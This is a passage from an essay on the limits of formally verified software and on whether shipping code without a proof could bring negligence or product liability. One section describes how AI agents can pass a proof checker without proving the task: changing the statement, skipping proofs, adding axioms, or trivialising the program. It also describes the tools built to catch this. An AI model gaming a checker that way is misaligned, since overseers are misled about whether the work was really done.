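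Proofs about compiled code, like those for the 123 libraries and for Signal, do not depend on the compiler being correct, but they do depend on a model of the processor, which can also be wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers on huge numbers of random C programs. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction with a number too large for its field, because its model of the PowerPC processor did not include the size limit. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, caught the mistake.

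### The fault is in a part nobody proved

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, reports 16 bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run on several cooperating machines) whose developers had published machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. One of these could make a system lose data if it crashed at the wrong moment while saving its state. Another three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

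Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that CompCert produced wrong programs because of errors in its front end, which reads the C source and had not been proved correct at the time.

A proof can also contain unproved parts. In Verus, a programmer can write "assume" before a statement to make the tool accept it as true without proof. In the case study in *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), such lines, and lemmas that relied on unproved functions, concealed weak specifications while Verus still reported the code as verified. A reader can search for these lines, but has to know they exist. Proving the connecting code as well reduces the problem, and cheap proofs make that more practical. Hardware and human users will always be outside the proof.

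### The proof checker is wrong

A bug in the proof checker itself is the rarest of the five failures. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, which is now called Rocq. In 2015, for example, researchers proved a contradiction using a bug in a component that speeds up checking, which mishandled data types with more than 255 cases. Once a checker accepts one contradiction, it will accept a proof of anything.

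A person writing an honest proof is unlikely to trigger a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid proof. An AI agent that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to trigger one, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

Running a proof through several checkers written by different people guards against a bug in any one checker, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Lean already has independent checkers, including one written in Rust. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project that used this approach for clingo, a program that solves problems stated as logical rules. AI agents modified clingo to output a proof of each answer, and two checkers, one based on Isabelle and one on Verus, had to accept every proof in a large set of benchmarks. This made clingo about 16% slower.

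The Verus checker copies its specifications line by line from the Isabelle checker, so neither checker would catch a wrong definition of a correct answer. The agents therefore compared the Isabelle definition with clingo's answers on 958 small problems, and the two agreed every time.

Even a perfect checker can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. *RAIN* (2026) lists three ways for an AI agent to pass Rocq's check without proving what it was asked to prove. It can change the statement, use a command that skips a proof, or add an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. RAIN's verifier rejects all three. Lean's Comparator tool serves the same purpose, and *AutoSpec* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, counts a proof only if Comparator accepts it.

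An agent can also change the program until it is trivially safe. According to *Pre-QED*, Anthropic and Theorem discouraged this by penalising changes to the libraries and logging and auditing each one. These tools can establish that the agent proved the agreed theorem, but the people who wrote the theorem must still judge whether it was the right one.

### Should people call software "formally verified"?

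Keles argues that people should talk about particular properties of a particular program instead of "formally verified software." The cases above strongly support him, since people could apply the term "formally verified" to seL4, to a library whose harness reads once, and to a Dafny program that does not state what its result should be.

The label "formally verified" has already caused a public quarrel. In February, the cryptography firm Symbolic Software published *Verification Theatre* (2026), which reported five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified cryptographic code. By Symbolic Software's account, Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its pull requests offering fixes, and accused it of bad faith. A week later, Cryspen published a long response about the strengths and limits of formal verification. A label that named the proved properties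 and the files they covered would have given the two firms specific claims to dispute.

The LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* says that formal verification is an obvious use for AI, but that too many people assume formal work is automatically good.

A proof still removes whole classes of failure, and the testing studies support this. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no errors in the optimising stages that its proof covered, whereas every other compiler they tested had errors there. Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. Treating a proof as just another kind of test report because of the five failures would be a worse mistake than overselling it, as marketing departments do.

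But this evidence fits Keles's wording better than the old wording, because each result concerns a named property of a named part. The pump's maker could write that, on this processor, this version of the lookup function returns dose n for every n from 1 to the length of the list, and "none" otherwise, provided that the stated length is correct. A hospital engineer who read that might ask who checks the length and whether midnight is hour 0 or hour 1, which the words "formally verified pump" would not prompt them to ask.

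## Could it become negligent to ship software without a proof?

No well-known court decision has treated a missing machine-checked proof as negligence. Proofs used to cost millions, so nobody could seriously argue that a careful firm would have paid for one, and AI has made them cheap only very recently. Shipping unproved software would not be negligent by itself, because negligence law requires an injury. But someone injured by the software might now argue that a careful firm would have proved the code, and that the proof would have prevented the harm.

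### Why negligence suits over software are rare

A jury in a negligence case usually asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's place. That is hard to answer for programmers because they have never agreed on how to write software carefully. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes sharply divided camps and little evidence that any approach is safer than another. Even if a plaintiff finds an expert who would have worked differently, the defendant can find one who would have done the same.

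The economic loss rule blocks many of the remaining claims. Under it, most American courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial harm. Judges worry that such losses could spread without limit, and they expect the parties to divide the risk by contract. If the infusion pump gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient can claim for the injury and the resulting medical bills and lost wages. If the pump's software instead stops working and the hospital cancels a day of appointments, the hospital's lost income is pure economic loss. The hospital normally has to rely on its contract with the pump's maker, and software contracts usually limit the maker's liability severely.

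The rule has exceptions. Choi explains that a minority of courts allow claims for financial loss if the loss has a clear limit, that the rule does not apply to professional malpractice, and that it has not blocked some data-breach claims. But most software failures cost people money without injuring anyone, so the rule keeps most of them out of negligence law.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the result a "liability wall". No statute created it, so judges could weaken it without new legislation. Ball sees this starting to happen, for example in the litigation over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and led to car crashes.

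### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The best-known current case concerns missing tests. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. According to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*, Delta alleged that CrowdStrike "cut corners" and failed to test the update before releasing it worldwide. Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million.

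On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claim of gross negligence to go ahead. Gross negligence means failing to take even slight care, so it is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* quotes the judge's summary of Delta's main allegation, that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are correct and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so she did not find that this one was true.

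The ruling was less favorable to Delta on damages. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports that the judge was not persuaded by Delta's argument that the economic loss rule did not apply. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects its contract with Delta to cap any damages in the single-digit millions. The judge let Delta pursue a claim of computer trespass, because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates, but she dismissed at least part of its fraud claim. Delta had already withdrawn a product liability claim. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) treated the ruling as a defeat for Delta, while KSL reported that Delta could pursue much of its suit.

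The court has not yet decided whether CrowdStrike was careless. According to CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the period to April 30, 2026, the two sides were still in discovery, when each must hand over evidence. No trial date or settlement appears to have followed. Stranded passengers brought a separate class action, which a federal court in Texas dismissed in June 2025. According to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025), the court held that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims, so it did not have to consider how careful CrowdStrike had been.

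In its August 2024 technical review, CrowdStrike traced the crashes to code that tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The faulty list function makes the same kind of mistake when n is 0. An attempt to prove that CrowdStrike's code never read outside the list, whatever the update contained, would have failed and exposed the bug. Delta does not need to argue that CrowdStrike should have attempted a proof, because a test on one computer is much cheaper and easier to explain to a jury. Plaintiffs will probably rely on missing proofs only when ordinary testing would not have found the bug.

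### The Hand formula

American lawyers often use a formula from a case about a sunken barge to weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and began to leak. Its attendant had gone ashore, so nobody noticed the leak in time to pump out the water. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

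Suppose that proving one software component correct costs $4 million, that the component has a 2% chance of failing in any year, and that a failure would cause $5 million of harm. The expected harm is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000 a year, so a firm that declines to spend $4 million on the proof is not negligent.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost to $30,000, roughly what the no-crash proof of an average open-source library might cost. By skipping the proof, the firm would save $30,000 but expose other people to $100,000 of expected harm, which seems negligent.

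In deciding whether a firm was negligent to ship software without a proof, only the harm the proof would have prevented counts. A proof that software won't crash doesn't prevent harm from a wrong specification or a broken sensor. If failures are expected to cause $100,000 of harm a year and the proof would stop a fifth of them, its benefit is $20,000 a year, and the firm can reasonably refuse to spend $30,000 on it.

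But the firm pays for the first proof once and runs the risk every year. Over five years the proof prevents $100,000 of harm, or about $87,000 if the firm discounts later years at 5%. The benefit exceeds the cost after 18 months. This assumes that the code stays the same. If new features require another $20,000 of proof work in each of the four later years, the total cost is $110,000 and the firm is again free to refuse. The five-year benefit exceeds the cost only if that later work costs less than $17,500 a year.

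| Cost of the proof | Failures it would stop | Period | Harm prevented | Would a careful firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | All | 1 year | $100,000 | No |
| $30,000 | All | 1 year | $100,000 | Yes |
| $30,000 | One in five | 1 year | $20,000 | No |
| $30,000 | One in five | 5 years | $100,000 | Yes |
| $30,000, then $20,000 a year | One in five | 5 years | $100,000 | No |

A proof also prevents more harm when more products use the component. If ten manufacturers build the component into their products and each faces the same risk, one proof prevents $200,000 of harm a year, nearly seven times its initial cost. A duty to prove code would therefore make most sense for components that many products share.

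The numbers in a real case would be much less certain. Hand gave none in his opinion, and most juries hear about reasonable care but never see the formula. Some cases are easy to decide without precise numbers, though. If a test on one computer would have cost CrowdStrike $1,000 in staff time, the company should have run it if the chance of a failure on this scale was more than one in 500,000, counting only Delta's alleged losses.

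### AI is making bugs easier to find and exploit

The 2% chance of failure will not stay constant, since attackers can now use AI to look for bugs. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes an April 2026 announcement in which Anthropic said one of its newest models had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and web browser.

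Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public record of the bugs that Claude finds in open-source software. As of November 2, the volunteers and companies that maintain this software were receiving more security reports than before, and Anthropic was considering their workload when it contacted them. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in that month's update, mainly because many reports were duplicates.

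These are bugs that defenders found, not attacks, but an attacker with a similar model can search the same code. If this raised the yearly chance of failure from 2% to 3%, and the proof still stopped a fifth of failures, its benefit in the first year would be $30,000, equal to its cost. The proof would probably stop a larger share, because the extra failures would be attacks, and attackers often exploit memory errors, which even the weakest proofs rule out. If all the extra failures came from attacks on memory errors, the proof would cut the yearly chance of failure by 1.4 percentage points (a fifth of the original 2%, plus the new 1%). Its yearly benefit would be $70,000, more than twice its cost.

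The same models also help defenders. A maintainer who runs one before each release and fixes what it finds lowers the chance of failure, perhaps for much less than $30,000. Whether a product's risk rises or falls may depend mostly on how quickly its users install fixes. Old devices that rarely receive updates, such as hospital pumps, seem likely to fare worst.

A firm might object that a criminal caused the harm. Under existing law, an intervening act by someone else can release a careless defendant if nobody could have foreseen it. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger, and firms will find it harder to call an attack unforeseeable when AI companies are announcing thousands of vulnerabilities. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* goes further and proposes a central database of AI failures. Once a kind of failure had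 appeared in it often enough, developers would have a duty to guard against it, even if they had never looked at the database. The proposal concerns AI systems, but a similar rule could apply to ordinary software bugs.

### Can a whole industry be careless?

Almost no software firm proves its code correct, and a defendant would point this out. In American law, industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Hand.

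In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs on the route had radios, heard the weather forecasts and took shelter. Only one company made a practice of supplying its tugs with receivers, so the owner of the two tugs had done what most of the industry did. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner was liable anyway, because a suitable radio cost little and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. He wrote that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

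A cheap proof is similar in price to the radio in *The T.J. Hooper*, and a few companies, such as Airbus and Amazon, already use proofs. But a tug owner could buy a radio in a shop, while a software firm needs a new proof for each program and has to decide what that proof should establish. Choi writes that a reasonable AI developer would have to know the field's common techniques, but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. Proofs about ordinary x86 programs were still research in October 2026, so a firm that shipped such a program last summer without a proof is unlikely to be found negligent under *The T.J. Hooper*.

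The comparison is closer when somebody else has already written the proof. Suppose a proved and corrected version of a library is available free for the pump's processor, but the pump's maker keeps shipping an old version with a known bug. The maker would only have to install and test the new version. A jury could find the maker negligent for not doing so without deciding whether anyone ought to commission proofs.

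*Helling v. Carey* (1974) went further than *The T.J. Hooper*, because the defendants were doctors. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors missed for years though a simple pressure test would have revealed it. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's Supreme Court held that the doctors were negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless.

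The Hand formula shows why the judges found this persuasive. If a test cost $5, finding one case among 25,000 patients would cost $125,000, and a young woman's sight is worth more than that. This leaves out the cost of following up false alarms, which may be considerable when so many healthy people are tested. The equivalent for software would be the hours programmers spend on proofs that fail when the code has no bug but the specification is badly written.

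Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that required patients to show that a doctor had fallen short of the skill, care and learning possessed by others in the profession. Many saw it as an attempt to overturn *Helling*, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the same court held that it had not done so. Legislators had changed "practiced" in an earlier draft to "possessed", so a doctor could still be negligent for not using skills that the profession had. If courts start to require proofs, software companies will probably ask legislators for protection, as doctors did.

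In medicine and law, courts have usually deferred to professional custom. They hold a doctor liable for departing from what doctors do, but they accept a minority school of thought that has its own established practice. Choi thinks this standard is arguably a better fit for AI developers too, because their methods are changing too fast for a single rule. Obviously unacceptable practices would still be negligent, and experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court.

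The choice between these standards could decide a case about a missing proof. If a jury may ask what developers should have done, it can find that the whole industry has lagged. Under a customary standard, proving code and only testing it would look like two legitimate schools of practice, and a missing proof would not count against a developer until proving had become customary.

Professional status would also remove a defense, because the economic loss rule does not apply to malpractice. A company in Delta's position could then recover its financial losses, but only if it showed that the software's maker had departed from custom. But courts have been reluctant to treat programmers as professionals. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to create a tort of "computer malpractice", reasoning that work does not carry greater liability just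 because it is complicated and important.

### Would the proof have prevented this injury?

Even if a careful firm would have paid for a proof, the injured person in a civil case has to show that the proof would, more likely than not, have prevented the injury. The share of failures that a proof would stop, a fifth in the example above, helps to decide whether the firm should have paid for it, but the injured person still has to show that this particular bug was probably in that fifth.

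Suppose the bug in the infusion pump's list function causes the injury. The patient's expert can have an AI agent try to prove that the shipped version never reads outside the list, and show that the attempt fails until the expert adds the missing check. This is better evidence than an opinion about what more testing might have found, and cheap AI has made it affordable for plaintiffs as well as firms.

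If the specification numbered the doses from 1 and the pump numbered the hours from 0, the patient would lose on this point, because a proof against that specification would have succeeded and the pump would still have given the wrong dose. The patient might argue instead that the maker wrote the specification carelessly, but that claim does not depend on whether anyone made a proof.

Cases between these two are open to argument, because the expert writes the specification after the accident. Almost any bug looks easy to prevent if the expert can choose the theorem after seeing the bug. Htin warns that when nobody can say what precaution a reasonable developer owed, courts tend to infer negligence from the accident itself. A fair comparison would use the specification that a careful firm would have written before release. That specification might come from the firm's own requirements documents,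 or it might be a standard theorem that the program does not crash.

A plaintiff who argues that software should have shipped with a proof has a stronger case when the harm came from a crash or memory error. The plaintiff can point to a general property, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory, without tailoring it to the accident, and the defendant cannot easily say that nobody would have thought of it. Full functional correctness is much harder to use in court, because each side can propose its own version of what a careful specification would have included.

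The expert should also use the tools that existed when the firm released the software. A model from late 2026 may prove in a day what no model could have proved a year earlier. If a firm shipped a pump in 2024, a proof completed today shows that the pump's code can be proved correct, but not that the firm could have proved it at a reasonable price then.

### Small developers, old code and cheaper precautions

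Reasonable care is an objective standard. As Choi explains, an unpaid hobbyist has to know what a reasonably careful developer would know, just as a newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as anyone else. The Hand formula also leaves out whether the defendant could afford the precaution. Small developers still have some protection, because a program with few users can do little damage. If the expected harm is $5,000 a year and a proof would prevent a fifth of it, the benefit over five years is $5,000, far below the $30,000 cost.

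The difficult case is a small developer whose work ends up in many large products, such as a volunteer who maintains a library that thousands of companies use. Under the formula alone, the volunteer should buy the proof, because a single bug could do enormous harm. Few people would think that fair, and the volunteer would probably stop publishing the library. Htin relies on a principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that the law should put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. A pump manufacturer that sells the library inside its product can pay for a proof more easily than the volunteer, and several manufacturers could share the price.

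Proving old code correct costs more, and the proof has less time to pay for itself. A bank with a COBOL program might first have to pay for a mathematical model of the language and tools to use it. If the model and proof together cost $500,000 and would prevent $20,000 of harm a year, they aren't worth buying for a program the bank plans to replace in two years. The bank may still have to take cheaper steps, such as disconnecting the program from the internet.

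Cheaper precautions are probably the best defense for everyone else too. Suppose a firm rewrites its component in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which either rules out memory errors or stops the program before they do damage. The rewrite costs $10,000 and prevents $80,000 of the $100,000 in harm that the proof would have prevented over five years. A proof would now prevent only the other $20,000, so a careful firm would not spend $30,000 on it. Better tests, or an AI model that searches for bugs, would have a similar effect.

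A substitute for proof has to fit the danger, however. A Rust program that tries to read past the end of a list normally stops, but a stopped pump can also injure a patient. CrowdStrike's faulty code ran in the Windows kernel, where such a stop would have crashed the computers anyway. Even in Rust, a programmer would have had to decide what the software should do when the 21st value was missing. Proof has the greatest advantage over the alternatives where the program must keep running and behave correctly.

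### Proposals to change the standard

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main way to hold developers of large AI models liable, but wants courts to extend it. Developers would owe compensation for some purely financial or emotional harm if a model behaved much as a human wrongdoer would. Victims could also take a case to a jury without separate evidence of carelessness if a model plainly fell short of legitimate safety expectations. Product liability law already has a similar rule for products that malfunction.

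If courts applied the malfunction rule to AI agents that write and install code, an injured person might not have to name a missing precaution. A developer could then offer a proof in its defense, as evidence that it had been careful, and a developer without one would have to explain the failure in some other way. Ramakrishnan's proposal concerns the behavior of AI models, however, and it is unclear whether a court would extend it to a bug in a finished program that a model had written months earlier.

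Htin proposes a presumption of negligence when an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless its developer can show that it followed a recognised process for managing risk. Such processes rarely call for machine-checked proofs, so a developer could satisfy this rule without any. In Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that traditional software should "undoubtedly" keep its protection from lawsuits, but he doubts that the protection will last for AI. The two categories are hard to separate when an AI model has written an ordinary accounting program, and Ball's argument does not settle which one applies.

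Choi places some hope in official standards. Under existing law, breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself, and complying with a good technical standard is persuasive evidence of care. If a regulator required a proof that the software reading network data in a medical device cannot crash, courts would not have to decide whether reasonable care required one. A plaintiff would only have to show that the maker lacked the proof and that this caused the injury.

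Liability could also discourage firms from attempting proofs. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason not to investigate the risks of their own models. Proof attempts create the same problem, because a failed attempt leaves a dated record of the input that breaks the program. If the firm ships anyway, a plaintiff can use that record as evidence that the firm knew about the bug, when it could otherwise have said it didn't know.

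## When is software a defective product, and could a missing proof make it one?

A patient who sues a pump's maker under strict liability must show that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. In both Europe and the United States, a missing proof is not in itself a defect, because it doesn't change how the product behaves. If two pumps run identical code and only one maker has proved it correct, the pumps are equally safe. Proofs can still matter as evidence, and they are relevant to a European defense for defects that nobody could have discovered.

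### What the new European rules cover

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the date as 10 December, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for years. No court has yet applied the new rules.

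Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old rules (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The new definition includes software, whether it runs inside a device, on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". A specification or a proof file is probably information too, so a mistake in one would matter only if it led to a defective program.

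A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court asks what the public at large may expect, not what the particular patient expected, and the public may expect especially high safety from life-sustaining medical devices. The court considers everything relevant, including foreseeable use and cybersecurity rules, but a warning label doesn't make an unsafe product safe.

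A product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market, so a patient cannot win a claim over a pump just by showing that a competitor sells one with proved software. That would change if a safety law required a proof, because a pump without one would then lack the safety required by law. No EU law now requires a machine-checked proof of ordinary commercial software.

Updates extend the maker's responsibility beyond the day of sale. Normally a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That argument fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. A product stays within the maker's control for as long as the maker can send it updates. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a maker who could have fixed a security hole and did not may have to pay for the resulting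 injury. If the hospital had the fix and failed to install it, the maker is not liable for the missing update. The maker's liability is not reduced if a criminal exploited the hole, although in a negligence case the criminal's act can reduce it.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. They cannot claim for property used only for work, or for data used for work even part of the time. If a faulty update wipes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, unless they have a backup and so lose nothing. A freelance designer cannot claim for lost client files.

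The directive does not cover pure economic loss, and American negligence law usually doesn't either. Delta could not have used these rules against CrowdStrike, because Delta is a company, and a stranded passenger could not have used them to recover the cost of a wasted hotel booking. National contract and negligence law may still help both. Where the directive does apply, no contract can limit what the injured person recovers, so a software seller cannot use the clauses that limit its liability to customers against an injured patient.

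Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. They lose the exemption if they charge for the software, or if they take users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The exemption doesn't cover a company that builds the software into a product, so a pump maker is liable for bugs in a volunteer's library even though the volunteer is not. That gives the pump maker a good reason to pay for a proof of the library.

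### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person rarely has the code. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean writing new documents. A patient could ask for the specification, the list of assumptions and the logs of any failed proof attempts. Sending those logs through the company's lawyers may not keep them secret, because communications with in-house counsel are not privileged in many member states, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

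The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but in several situations the court presumes part of the case. The maker may try to disprove any of these presumptions.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | How it might arise with a pump |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The defect | The maker withholds its proof logs |
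| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect | A future rule requires proof that the pump's network code cannot crash, and there is none |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The defect | The pump stops in the middle of an infusion |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of the defect | Causation | The patient's blood pressure collapses after the pump stops |
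| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, causation or both | A machine-learning model chose the dose |

Courts are supposed to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Cheap proof could work against patients here, because if an AI agent can find the bug in a weekend, the maker can argue that the difficulty was not excessive. That argument is weak if the patient cannot get the code, and it may succeed in some countries but not others. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted this presumption in less demanding language, which may or may not be compatible with the directive.

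### Which countries have adopted it

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Another twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, with a vote planned for 25 November.

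Delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that is late in writing the directive into national law, a patient would have to sue the pump maker under the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The patient might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

### A defect that nobody could have discovered

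A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Lawyers call this the development risk defense. Under the directive, the standard is the most advanced objective knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the maker actually knew.

The 1985 directive had nearly the same defense, which the EU's Court of Justice explained in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute referred to what a producer of similar goods "might be expected" to have discovered, and the Commission complained that this excused any producer who was no worse than its competitors. The court rejected the complaint for lack of evidence that British judges would read the statute that way. But it held that producers are judged against the most advanced research accessible when the product went on sale, not against their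 industry's practices and safety standards. The court's adviser in the case suggested that a European manufacturer might not have access to the findings of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal.

This is harsher than American negligence law, where common practice in an industry is at least evidence of reasonable care. A pump maker sued in Germany gains nothing by showing that no other pump maker proves its code. Methods and tools for proving properties of compiled programs were public by October 2026, so a maker who sells a pump in January 2027 will struggle to argue that no one could have discovered an out-of-bounds read in its code.

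The defense depends on whether anybody could have discovered the defect, regardless of cost, so cheaper proofs do not narrow it. A team of experts could have discovered the bug in the list function in 2015, either by a proof or by one test with n equal to 0. The defense was therefore already unavailable for that bug when proofs cost $345 a line.

Easier proof matters more for large programs. If effort grows with the square of a program's size, as the seL4 team estimates, a hand proof of an 87,000-line program would have taken more than a thousand person-years. A maker could reasonably have argued that a bug in such a program was undiscoverable, but that argument gets weaker as AI agents verify larger programs. As in a negligence case, a failed proof by the patient's expert should count only if the expert used tools that were available at the relevant time.

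The relevant time may be later than the sale. If a maker can still update its pumps, they remain within its control, and the recital (explanatory note) on this defense refers to knowledge during the whole period of control. On that reading, a maker who sold a pump in 2027 and could still update it in 2031 would be liable for defects that the tools available in 2031 could find. But the article refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the period of control, so a maker might argue that it only has to show that the defect was undiscoverable at the time of sale. The recital makes the longer period more plausible, but a court will have to decide.

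#### The case that proof tools are irrelevant

Courts under the 1985 directive disagreed about whether the defense for undiscoverable defects requires the type of flaw to be unknown, or only the flaw in the particular product to be undetectable. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the defense does not cover a known kind of flaw that slips through inspection, in a case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. An English judge reached a similar result in 2001 in *A v National Blood Authority*, on blood that carried hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donations were infected but had no test to find them, and the judge held that the defense was unavailable once the risk was known. In 1999, however, an Amsterdam court accepted the defense for a transfusion that carried HIV, because no test could have detected the virus in that particular donation.

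Under the German and English approach, proof tools are irrelevant to the defense for nearly all software bugs. Programmers have known for decades that programs can read past the ends of lists, so a maker could not rely on the defense for such a bug even if no tool could have found it. Cheap proof narrows the defense only if courts follow the Amsterdam judges, whose reasoning would treat a new proof tool like a better blood test, as a way to find defects that were previously undetectable.

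A software maker could reply that a literal test would leave software with no defense, because anyone could in principle discover almost any bug by reading the code carefully enough. Yet legislators kept the defense when they extended the law to software, and they added wording about the period of control that matters mainly for products containing software. A court might therefore ask what a skilled person would have had reason to look for, and with what tools. Cost and custom would then be relevant again, and a maker could say that proving a whole pump correct was still a research project in 2027. This reading is hard to reconcile with the 1997 judgment, and I don't expect it to prevail for a familiar kind of bug.

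The defense is more likely to survive for new kinds of attack. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors run instructions ahead of time and then discard the results. The discarded work leaves traces from which an attacker can recover secret data. A proof from 2010 would not have revealed the problem, because its model of the processor would not have included those traces. More generally, a proof cannot reveal a kind of flaw that nobody has thought to model, which is the kind this defense covers.

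Member states may also drop the defense. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, that Hungary limits it for medicines, and that Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

### The American test of a defective design

American product liability is state law, and many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative must have been available when the product was sold, or reasonably could have been, but it need not have been on the market. An expert can describe it without building a prototype. Some states instead ask what safety an ordinary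 consumer would expect, either as the main test or as an option.

Judges weigh the costs and benefits of the alternative design much as they would weigh a precaution under the Hand formula. Strict liability for design defects is therefore less strict than its name suggests, and the defendant can argue that the alternative was too slow, too expensive or dangerous in some other way.

A plaintiff might argue that a proved version of a component is a reasonable alternative design. For the list function, the alternative design is the same code with a check that n is at least 1. The proof is evidence that the corrected version has no other out-of-bounds read and that the check would have cost almost nothing, but it is not part of the design. A proved component helps the plaintiff more when the complaint is about a whole module that was likely to fail somewhere. Microsoft already uses parsers with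 machine-checked proofs in the network code of Hyper-V, which lets one physical computer run several virtual ones. A plaintiff could cite these as a working alternative to a hand-written parser, and the defendant would answer that a hospital pump has a different processor and far less memory.

The plaintiff may find it easier to claim a manufacturing defect, which exists when a product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. This claim doesn't require showing an alternative design. Courts usually apply it to a single faulty unit from an assembly line, and they tend to treat a software bug as a design matter because it is present in every copy. But a formal specification states the intended design unusually exactly, so if a firm writes one and ships code that violates it, the plaintiff can argue that every copy departs from the design. A firm that wrote no specification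 would be harder to sue on this ground, which would perversely reward firms for leaving the intended design vague.

### Do American courts treat software as a product?

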